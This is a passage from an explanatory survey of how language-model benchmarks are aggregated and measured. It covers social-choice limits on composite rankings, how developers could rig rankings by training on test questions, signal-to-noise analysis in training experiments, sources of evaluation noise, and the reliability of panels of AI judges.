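- The answer is a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If every benchmark ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two.
- No single benchmark decides the order regardless of the others.

The win rate violates the fourth condition, often called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and pairwise majority violates the second. Ranking models by one chosen benchmark alone violates only the last condition.

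Arrow's theorem does not cover the mean score, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order. The mean score avoids cycles and keeps added models from changing how the others rank, but only by assuming that points on different benchmarks are comparable. A benchmark with a wide spread of scores can dominate the total, and Zhang and Hardt compare such a benchmark to the single deciding benchmark that Arrow's last condition forbids. The theorem does not cover the mean standardised score either, but adding models can still change how that rule ranks the existing ones.

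### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how large they are in practice. To measure them, Zhang and Hardt defined two quantities.

Diversity measures how much the benchmarks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* benchmarks and *m* models, they add up each model's ranks over all benchmarks and calculate

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

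where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. If all the benchmarks agree, the totals are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are nearly equal and diversity is close to 1. In the invented table, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, so Σ is 14 and diversity is 0.72.

Sensitivity measures how far the overall ranking can move under changes that should not matter. For composites based on mean scores, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of a benchmark's answer labels with random ones. They used an algorithm to search for the noise levels that changed the overall ranking most. On average, replacing labels at random shrinks every gap on that benchmark by the same proportion and leaves the order of the models on it unchanged. In the invented table, replacing more than 80% of the labels on benchmarks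 4 and 5 would shrink B's leads there to less than 6 points, and A would overtake B on mean score.

For composites based on win rates, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the most disruptive set of other models to add. They measured the disruption by the share of model pairs that changed order and by the longest move any one model made, as a fraction of the longest possible move.

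Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse composites were more sensitive. Across the mean-score composites, seven of which were established benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the longest move. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the search could reverse 11% of its pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six very different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54% of its pairs, slightly more than a random reordering would on average. The correlations were lower for the win-rate composites, 0.61 and 0.50. Eleven of these composites were established benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the difference may be due to missing scores, which they had to estimate.

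These sensitivities are worst cases, and the search could leave as little as 1% of a benchmark's labels intact. This nearly deletes the benchmark, which is not an irrelevant change if it was the only test of some skill. When the search had to keep at least half of the labels on every benchmark, it could still reverse 13% of the pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and it could move one model by 45% of the length of the ranking.

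The diversity measure also doesn't distinguish benchmarks that disagree because they test different skills from those that disagree because they are noisy. Many noisy tests of one skill would have high diversity, but averaging them would still be sensible. If the tests measure different skills, the ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. In the extreme case, two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders, and no composite can agree with both. Choosing dissimilar benchmarks to reduce shared error can therefore make the ranking more dependent on the weights.

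### When majorities give a consistent ranking

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns of rankings under which pairwise majority never produces a cycle and meets Arrow's other conditions. The first two patterns guarantee this only when the number of voters is odd.

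Rankings are single-peaked if the models fit along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line could be model size, with small models best for speed and larger ones best for accuracy. Rankings of three models are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. The invented table meets this condition because B is never last, but the cycle A-B-C, B-C-A, C-A-B does not, because each model comes last once.

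Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. The invented table has this pattern too, since each voter ranks A either above both B and C or below both.

The third pattern is near-agreement, where any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

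To see how common these patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues paired each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 sets of metrics from HELM's MMLU results, which gave 3,486 combinations. They counted a pattern as present in a combination only if it held in all 57 subjects. The rankings were single-peaked in 40.9% of combinations, group-separable in 34.7% and in near-agreement in 13.2%. At least one pattern held in 46.5%.

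How often the rankings were single-peaked depended heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics measured accuracy and differed only in how exactly an answer had to match the key. When a combination used only these metrics, the rankings were single-peaked 99.0% of the time, which is unsurprising because the four measure nearly the same thing. The figure fell to 33.1% when the combination included running time or output length. The overall figure of 40.9% comes from breaking ties alphabetically, and breaking them at random lowered it to 30.3%.

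The patterns guarantee a consistent ranking, but a ranking can be consistent without them. Within individual subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. When one accuracy metric was combined with both time and length, it did so in 80.84% of cases. Cycles are therefore uncommon in these small sets of models, even though a search can find them in most subjects. Single-peaked rankings are less common in larger sets. With three metrics, they occurred in 92.6% of cases for three models but only 22.6% for nine.

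These results concern metrics within one subject, so they don't show how often whole benchmarks that test different skills fit the patterns. Gordienko and colleagues also tried 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data. Only four fitted one of the patterns, though 40 gave a consistent ranking.

When the full ranking has a cycle, they recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. This was true for another 21 OpenML datasets. If no such model exists, the tester can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from it based on the application's needs. This group was smaller than the full set of models for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

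A consistent ranking can still change by chance. In the MMLU data, the ranking by accuracy, time and length was recalculated on repeated new samples drawn from the test questions. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

### Near-duplicate benchmarks

If benchmarks count equally, all four rules give extra influence to a skill that several similar benchmarks test. In the invented table, adding two near-copies of benchmark 4 would give B a majority over A, four benchmarks to three. Someone could do this deliberately, but it also happens by accident when many benchmarks test a popular skill.

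Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose weighting benchmarks so that similar ones share weight. The designer first chooses a measure of how different two benchmarks are and represents each benchmark as a point in space, with similar benchmarks close together. The designer then draws a ball of the same radius around each point. Weight is spread evenly over the region the balls cover, and the weight at each location is split equally among the benchmarks whose balls contain it. A benchmark's final weight is its share of the total.

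For example, suppose three benchmarks lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 5, and the radius is 1. The balls are intervals of length 2. The intervals around the first two benchmarks overlap for a length of 1.8, so each benchmark gets half of that plus the 0.2 that only its own interval covers, for a total of 1.1. The third gets its whole interval, 2. The sum is 4.2, and the weights are 26%, 26% and 48%. Equal weighting would give the two similar benchmarks 67% between them.

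Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that in ordinary Euclidean space this weighting gives every benchmark some weight, gives near-duplicates nearly equal weights, and changes only slightly when a benchmark moves slightly. Adding a near-duplicate affects only benchmarks less than two radii away. Calculating the weights exactly is probably impractical for large collections, but random sampling gives a good approximation.

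A near-duplicate can still reduce the weight of a moderately similar benchmark. If two benchmarks are at 0 and 1, each has 50% of the weight. Adding an exact copy of the one at 0 reduces the other's weight to 44%, because three benchmarks now split the overlapping region instead of two.

The method also requires the designer to choose the distances, which can be as debatable as choosing the weights directly. If the distances were based on correlations between benchmark scores, a benchmark that produces pure noise would get the full weight of a distinct skill, because it correlates with nothing and so would be far from all the others. If they were based on the content of the tasks, noise would not raise a benchmark's weight, but a noisy benchmark on an unusual topic would still get a high weight.

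### Training on the benchmarks

A developer can also raise a model's rank by including benchmark questions and answers in its training data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many benchmarks a developer would need to train on to reach first place under each rule. In their calculations, training on a benchmark gives the model a perfect score on it and leaves all other scores unchanged, including those of other models.

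For rules based on rankings, this is the same problem as shift bribery in election theory, where someone pays voters to move one candidate up their lists. Finding the cheapest set of benchmarks is NP-hard for rank points and win rates, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because the researchers found exact answers for real leaderboards with standard software.

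The researchers treated each model in turn as the one a developer wants to promote. The table gives the median number of tests needed for MMLU (22 models) and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (4,507 models).

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
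| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the mean score, the developer can choose the tests where the model has the most room to improve, and a few large gains may be enough. Under pairwise majority, the model only needs to match or beat each rival on half of the tests. The win rate is harder to manipulate because a top model already beats nearly all the others on most tests. Suppose the leader has a win rate of 95% and the promoted model has 50% on every test. Training raises the promoted model's win rate to 100% on each chosen test and barely lowers the leader's, so the developer needs to train on about 90% of the tests to catch up.

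These medians describe a typical model, but developers of models near the top have more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would move 0.98% of models to first place under the mean score, 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, the figures are 14% for the mean score and 5% for each of the other two, but they are very uncertain because there are only 22 models. The win rate therefore has no clear advantage over pairwise majority in resisting cheating by the developers most likely to benefit from it.

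Real training on test data may raise scores by less than the calculations assume, and it can change performance on other tasks. The calculations also leave out manipulating a win rate by submitting extra models that score between the promoted model and its rival on tests where the promoted model does better, as C does for B in the invented table. HELM's maintainers originally chose the win rate because their tests used metrics on different scales. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM Capabilities switched to the mean score in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were in the comparison.

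## Training experiments: measuring signal and noise in benchmarks

Nobody knows the correct order of the models on a leaderboard, so nobody can measure how often a benchmark ranks them wrongly. Training experiments partly solve this problem. A developer choosing between two collections of training text usually can't afford to train a large model on each. Instead, the developer trains a small model on each, compares the two on benchmarks, and trains the large model on the text whose small model scored higher. Researchers who train both large models can check how often the benchmark led to the right choice.

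Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding in *Signal and Noise*. Their models have between 60 million and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The abstract reports 375 models and the main text reports 465, including 120 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from just four training runs.

One of the two measures of success was decision accuracy, the share of pairs of text collections that rank in the same order when small models are trained on them as when large models are. There were 25 models at each size, each trained on a different collection, which gives 300 pairs. The small models had 60 to 750 million parameters, and the large ones had about a billion. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

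A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts a larger model's result from its size and the amount of training text. Scaling-law error is the gap between the predicted and actual scores of a model with 13 billion parameters, as a percentage of the actual score.

### Signal, noise and their ratio

Heineman and colleagues define the two quantities as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

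noise = standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores

The signal is the spread in benchmark scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation, including any spread unrelated to the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The signal-to-noise ratio is this spread divided by the noise.

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so estimating noise from them requires no extra training. To test whether these estimates could replace ones that require training more models, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the training text. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting values and 86% of the variation in noise from text order.

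Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors of decision accuracy, but their ratio accounted for 63% of its variation across benchmarks. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, had about the same signal as MMLU (0.056 versus 0.054) but more than twice the noise (0.010 versus 0.004). The ranking of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the order of 89% of pairs of the billion-parameter models on MMLU, and 69% on CommonsenseQA.

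The 63% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried about 20 measures of spread and adopted the one whose ratio predicted best. Several others did almost as well, so choosing the best one probably inflated the figure only a little.

If 25 equally good models had independent, normally distributed scores, the best and worst would differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average, so a signal-to-noise ratio near 4 is not evidence of real differences between models. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that small models will order pairs the same way as large ones. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ratio was 28 for billion-parameter models, but the 150-million-parameter models ordered only 68% of the pairs correctly. The small models' order may have been stable but different from the large models' order.

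For scaling-law forecasts, the noise that matters is in the large model's score. This noise accounted for 43% of the variation in forecast error across tasks. If a score moves by 3% from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast within 1% of the final checkpoint's score is partly luck.

### Replacing right-or-wrong scores

On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems that models answer in writing, the signal-to-noise ratio was higher among models trained with more computation. Among models trained with about as much computation as the smallest model in OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the best and worst scores differed by 57% of the mean. The noise was 25% of the mean, so the ratio was 2.3. At the scale of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the spread fell to 41% of the mean, but the noise fell to 4%, so the ratio rose to 10.2.

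Small models solve almost none of these problems, so their scores are close to zero and mostly due to luck. In the decision experiment, the scores of the 150-million-parameter models put 153 of the 300 pairs (51%) in the right order.

The most effective remedy was to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer's text, instead of counting right answers. This measure, bits per byte, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the text in bytes. Suppose the correct answer is 10 bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of one in 1,024 scores 1 bit per byte, and a model that gives it about one in a million scores 2. Both models would nearly always fail the problem, but the first is closer to solving it. With this measure, Minerva MATH put 270 of the 300 pairs in the right order.

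The table compares each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Scaling-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
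| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.6 → 2.5 | 64.7% → 55.0% | 67.1% → 12.9% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77.0% → 83.7% | 2.3% → 0.4% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks and scaling-law error on 73%. SQuAD and BIG-Bench Hard are among the exceptions.

Decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and the large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It does not show whether bits per byte in small models also predicts which large model will solve more problems, which is what a developer usually cares about.

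### Averaging checkpoints and dropping subtasks

A developer can also reduce noise by averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. With bits per byte, averaging raised the decision accuracy of the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when the predictions came from models with 60 million parameters. With the usual scores, it rose more, from 62% to 77%. The effect on individual benchmarks was small. Of the 16 knowledge benchmarks in the main results, ten improved, five got slightly worse and one stayed the same. The figures for every mathematics and coding benchmark were identical with and without averaging, which may mean only final checkpoints were available for them.

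Averaging the small models' checkpoints reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percentage points, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it rose from 7.7 to 8.9. Averaging also helped developers who stop a training run early, because at almost every stage of training, a moving average of the scores predicted the final order better than a single checkpoint did.

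Another remedy was to keep only the subtasks with the highest signal-to-noise ratios. Keeping 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a higher ratio than the full benchmark and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, or about eight pairs in 300. AutoBencher is a collection of some 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, and keeping only six of its subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Some of these gains may come from selecting subtasks that did well by chance on these models.

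Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may reveal faulty questions. An earlier audit of MMLU found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is only weak support, because chance alone would put about seven of them there, and ten or more about 7% of the time.

Adding questions helped up to about 1,000, after which returns diminished on some benchmarks. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, predicted the order of large models better than the full MMLU benchmark did. AutoBencher, the largest of the 30 benchmarks, had the highest checkpoint noise in the comparison of benchmark sizes.

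Combining benchmarks didn't always reduce noise either. At the 32-billion-parameter scale, the average of the knowledge benchmarks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.0, while TriviaQA alone had a ratio of 27. The noise of the average was 5.6% of its mean, but no individual knowledge benchmark in the same results exceeded 2.1%. An average can't be noisier, relative to its mean, than every one of its parts, so the excess must come from benchmarks left out of those results or from scores missing at some checkpoints. Missing scores would move the average simply by changing which benchmarks it included.

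### Choice of questions and sampling of answers

Checkpoint noise doesn't include noise from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers. Their variances add up to the total variance.

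When two models answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels in the gap between their scores, *A* and *B*:

variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance is positive if both models tend to fail the same questions. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both models get the same 45 right and another 45 wrong, the first alone solves seven, and the second alone solves three. The first leads by 4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 7.1 points. A paired comparison gives 3.1 points, because the error then comes almost entirely from the ten questions on which the models differ.

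Pairing does not reduce prediction noise, because the randomness in each model's answers is independent of the other's. Averaging repeated answers does reduce it. Wang illustrates the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, for two models that each solve about half of the problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
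| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, prediction noise (from sampling the answers) was usually larger than data noise (from the choice of questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would also cut the standard error from prediction noise to a sixth of its original size, reducing the combined standard error to about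 a quarter of the original.

On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, data noise was larger than prediction noise at settings where the model's answers varied little, and smaller at settings where they varied more. The total noise hardly changed. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold when a judge gives the score.

A tester who repeats a benchmark a few times can estimate prediction noise more precisely from the question-by-question results than from the spread of the totals, because totals discard information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-by-question results.

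### Prompt wording, training seeds and the size of each source

The advice in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) seems to contradict Wang's. On MMLU, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy, and the terms involving prompt wording accounted for 2.7%. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget on new questions first, then on different prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

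Messing estimated a model's accuracy, which a different set of questions would change directly. Wang estimated the gap between two models on the same questions, where much of that variation cancels. A tester who wants to know how accurate a model is should generally add more questions. For comparing two similar models on a fixed set, collecting repeated answers to each question may help more.

Prompt wording has small effects in some settings and large ones in others. Accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, but Messing cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For fluency,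 which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and sampling 34%.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce the error caused by using only one wording. In Messing's formula, the variance from wording shrinks as the tester adds wordings, and the variance from judges shrinks as the tester adds judges. A confidence interval that accounts only for the questions therefore gets narrower as questions are added, while the error from wording and judges stays the same. In simulations, such intervals contained the true value less often as the benchmark grew. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies every factor before deciding which one to spend money on.

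On small competition sets, the choice of problems can add far more noise than answer sampling or training seeds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports repeated tests of fixed models on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Although each score averaged 32 answers per problem, its standard deviation over three random seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points. Three training runs with different seeds varied by about 0.3 points. For a model that scores 45%, choosing a different 30 problems could add a standard error of up to 9 points, if the model always solves some problems and never solves others.

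Wang objects to judging benchmark results against the variation between training runs or seeds, and cites Heineman and colleagues among those who do so. Suppose one model reliably solves 50 of 100 questions and another reliably solves 52, with no pattern to which ones each solves. Repeating the test would never change the result, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse it. In real training runs that differed only in seed, significant differences were more common than item sampling would predict on Natural Questions and less common on HellaSwag.

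Heineman and colleagues give BoolQ as an example of the opposite failure. This set of yes-or-no questions has low statistical variability because it is large, yet its scores jump from one checkpoint to the next. Their measure suits a developer who wants to know whether a ranking of smaller models will hold for larger ones on the same questions.

### Tasks with several right answers

Some tasks limit every model's score because they have many good answers and the benchmark stores only one. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a general version of this limit. The "reliability ceiling" of a task is

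*R** = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *X* is the prompt and *Y* is the target answer. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. A model sees only the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the target than the prompt does. Extra size or training can't change this. Majumdar's "reliability" is therefore a property of the task and not the agreement between repeated measurements.

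For example, suppose there are 16 equally likely prompts, each with four equally good answers of its own, and the benchmark stores one of the four at random. Identifying one of the 64 possible answers takes 6 bits, and the prompt supplies 4 of them, so *R** is 0.67. The best possible score under exact matching is lower, at 25%, because even a perfect model can only guess which of the four answers the benchmark stored.

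Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context can remove, such as the user's preferred style, and a part that remains because the right answer depends on taste. For programs, the ceiling depends on the scoring rule. Many programs can meet the same specification, so the ceiling is below 1 if the target is one particular text, but it is 1 if any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

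A low ceiling also makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model always gives a good answer and another does 80% of the time. If each good answer has a one-in-four chance of matching the stored one, they score 25% and 20%. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the gap falls from about 16 standard errors, if every good answer counted, to less than 3. If one model's style resembles that of the people who wrote the stored answers, it gains an advantage on every question, and adding questions won't remove that advantage.

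Bits per byte has the same weakness, because it measures the probability of one stored text. On MBPP, a model that prefers a correct program other than the stored one gets a worse result, and the measure's low noise doesn't correct this.

The result is mainly theoretical. As an illustration, Majumdar compared the best published scores across types of task. Most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum, while all the mathematics benchmarks that had levelled off had done so near the maximum. This fits the theory, but strict grading, faulty answer keys or a weakness common to the leading models could also stop scores from rising.

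### Low noise and validity

Low noise doesn't make a benchmark valid. If some training collections contain text that closely resembles a benchmark's questions, the models trained on them will score higher at every size. Signal and decision accuracy will both be high, but the differences in score may reflect familiarity with the questions more than skill.

Robustness to added noise has the same limitation. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 158 benchmarks using published results for 117 models. The index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how many capable models report a score on it. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the scores, the new ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the original. The correlation fell gradually as they added more noise.

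This test concerns the order of the benchmarks, not the models. Independent noise also partly cancels across many models, and it barely affects the part of the index that depends on which models report a score. Adding random noise doesn't reproduce the shared error that developers would introduce by publishing only their favourable results.

The index also shows why results from small models may not carry over to frontier systems. HellaSwag had the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any benchmark among models comparable to the smallest OLMo 2, at 40, but its ratio was only 8 at the 32-billion-parameter scale. Zhu and colleagues ranked it 142nd of 158 for models released between 2025 and April 2026, largely because scores had come close to the maximum. The ratio for a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH instead rose with scale, from 0.9 at the smallest OLMo 2 scale to more than 4 at the larger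 ones, so a developer who had dropped it after the small experiments would have lost a useful test.

The 30 benchmarks don't cover the long tasks that frontier systems carry out with tools. Bits per byte is harder to apply to these tasks because it requires access to the model's probabilities and a single text to score.

Dropping subtasks because they disagree with the rest can also narrow what a benchmark measures. Suppose a benchmark has eight subtasks on factual recall and two on calculation. Scores correlate at 0.6 within each group and at zero between the groups. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to the average correlation, gives a reliability of 0.86 for all ten. Dropping the two calculation subtasks raises it to 0.92, but the benchmark no longer tests calculation.

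Heineman and colleagues filter by signal-to-noise ratio rather than by agreement, so their method could keep a calculation subtask that separates models clearly. It would still remove a subtask that tests a skill on which the current models happen to be equally weak. Wang adds that when prediction noise is high, a few results can't reliably show that a question is flawed. Before dropping a subtask, a tester can check its answer key, collect repeated answers and try it on stronger models. If its results still disagree with the rest, the subtask may be measuring a different skill, and the tester can report its score separately.

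## Experiments with panels of AI judges

Most of the benchmarks in the training experiments have stored answers, which a program can compare with the model's answers. Summaries, reports and conversations usually have no single right text, so testers often ask a language model to grade them. The judge model reads the question, the answer and some grading instructions, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. In another format, it reads two answers and picks the better one.

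In a panel, several judges grade the same answer without seeing one another's verdicts, and a program takes the majority vote or the average score. If the judges are models from different developers, their biases may differ and partly cancel. Some biases do cancel. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) measured the correlation between an answer's length and its score for four judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (−0.18) and SmolLM2 tended to give them higher scores (0.23), but the correlation between length and the four judges' average score was only 0.01.

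### The first panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of small models as judges. Researchers had already tried using several large models, but most testers at the time used GPT-4 alone, which was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. The paper's panel had three cheaper models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5.

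The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of human graders on three sets of factual questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4, and cost about an eighth as much to run.

The panel's lead over its best member was much smaller. The panel was ahead by 0.014 on one set and 0.004 on another, and behind by 0.006 on the third. GPT-4's poor result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its kappa on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The study therefore supports replacing one expensive judge with three cheap ones, but it is weak evidence that three judges are more accurate than the best of them.

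### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a larger panel provides. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The main test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Kohli treated the most common human label as the correct answer. Another test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

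Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. On MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of signals gives 2.18 independent votes for nine judges with this correlation.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall (points) |
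|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, and on MNLI the difference was too small to matter. Removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it the most, by 1.3 points.

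All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, more than 99.9% of such verdicts would have been right. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

The result hardly depended on how Kohli asked the question. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

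### How the simulated independent panel works

The shortfall in the table depends on a simulation of how accurate nine similar judges would be if they made their errors independently. Kohli built it in four steps:

1. Divide the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is correct. A judge might, for example, call 20% of the "neither" items in the hardest group contradictions.
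3. For each item, draw one vote per judge at random using these frequencies, without regard to how the other judges voted, and take the majority.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times per item and calculate how often the majority is right.

The simulated judges make the same kinds of error at the same rates as the real ones, but they no longer fail together on particular items. Kohli also estimated the frequencies on half of the items and ran the simulation on the other half. The shortfall on MNLI barely changed, so overfitting does not explain it.

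But three groups account for difficulty only crudely. Within each group, the simulation treats all items with the same correct label as equally hard. If some of these items mislead every judge, as some cases do in the jury example, the real panel will fall short of the simulated one even if its members vote independently on each item. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share of the MNLI shortfall explained by difficulty from 6.8% to 13.5%. Grouping items by how much they confuse models, rather than by how much people disagree about them, might explain more.

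The 22 points are therefore an estimate of what the panel loses because its members fail on the same items. A tester could not expect to recover all of that loss by choosing different judges, because some items would mislead almost any judge.

### Contested items and uncertain truth

ChaosNLI contains many items on which people disagree, and Kohli drew a third of the sample from the most contested part of each dataset. If 49 people chose one label and 47 chose another, a judge that chooses the second label is only technically wrong, and all nine judges may make that choice. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 items. Of these, 36 came from the most contested third, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

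One of Kohli's comparisons helps estimate how much of the AI judges' error correlation comes from some items being more contested than others. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from those that people had given. The draws for each item were independent, so any correlation between their errors comes from differences in how contested the items are. The ten labels were worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which corresponds to error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Contested items might therefore account for about a fifth of the AI judges' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI. These estimates are rough because people and models find different items hard.

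Removing contested items did not remove the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes. It had even fewer on RewardBench, which does not use a human majority as its answer key.

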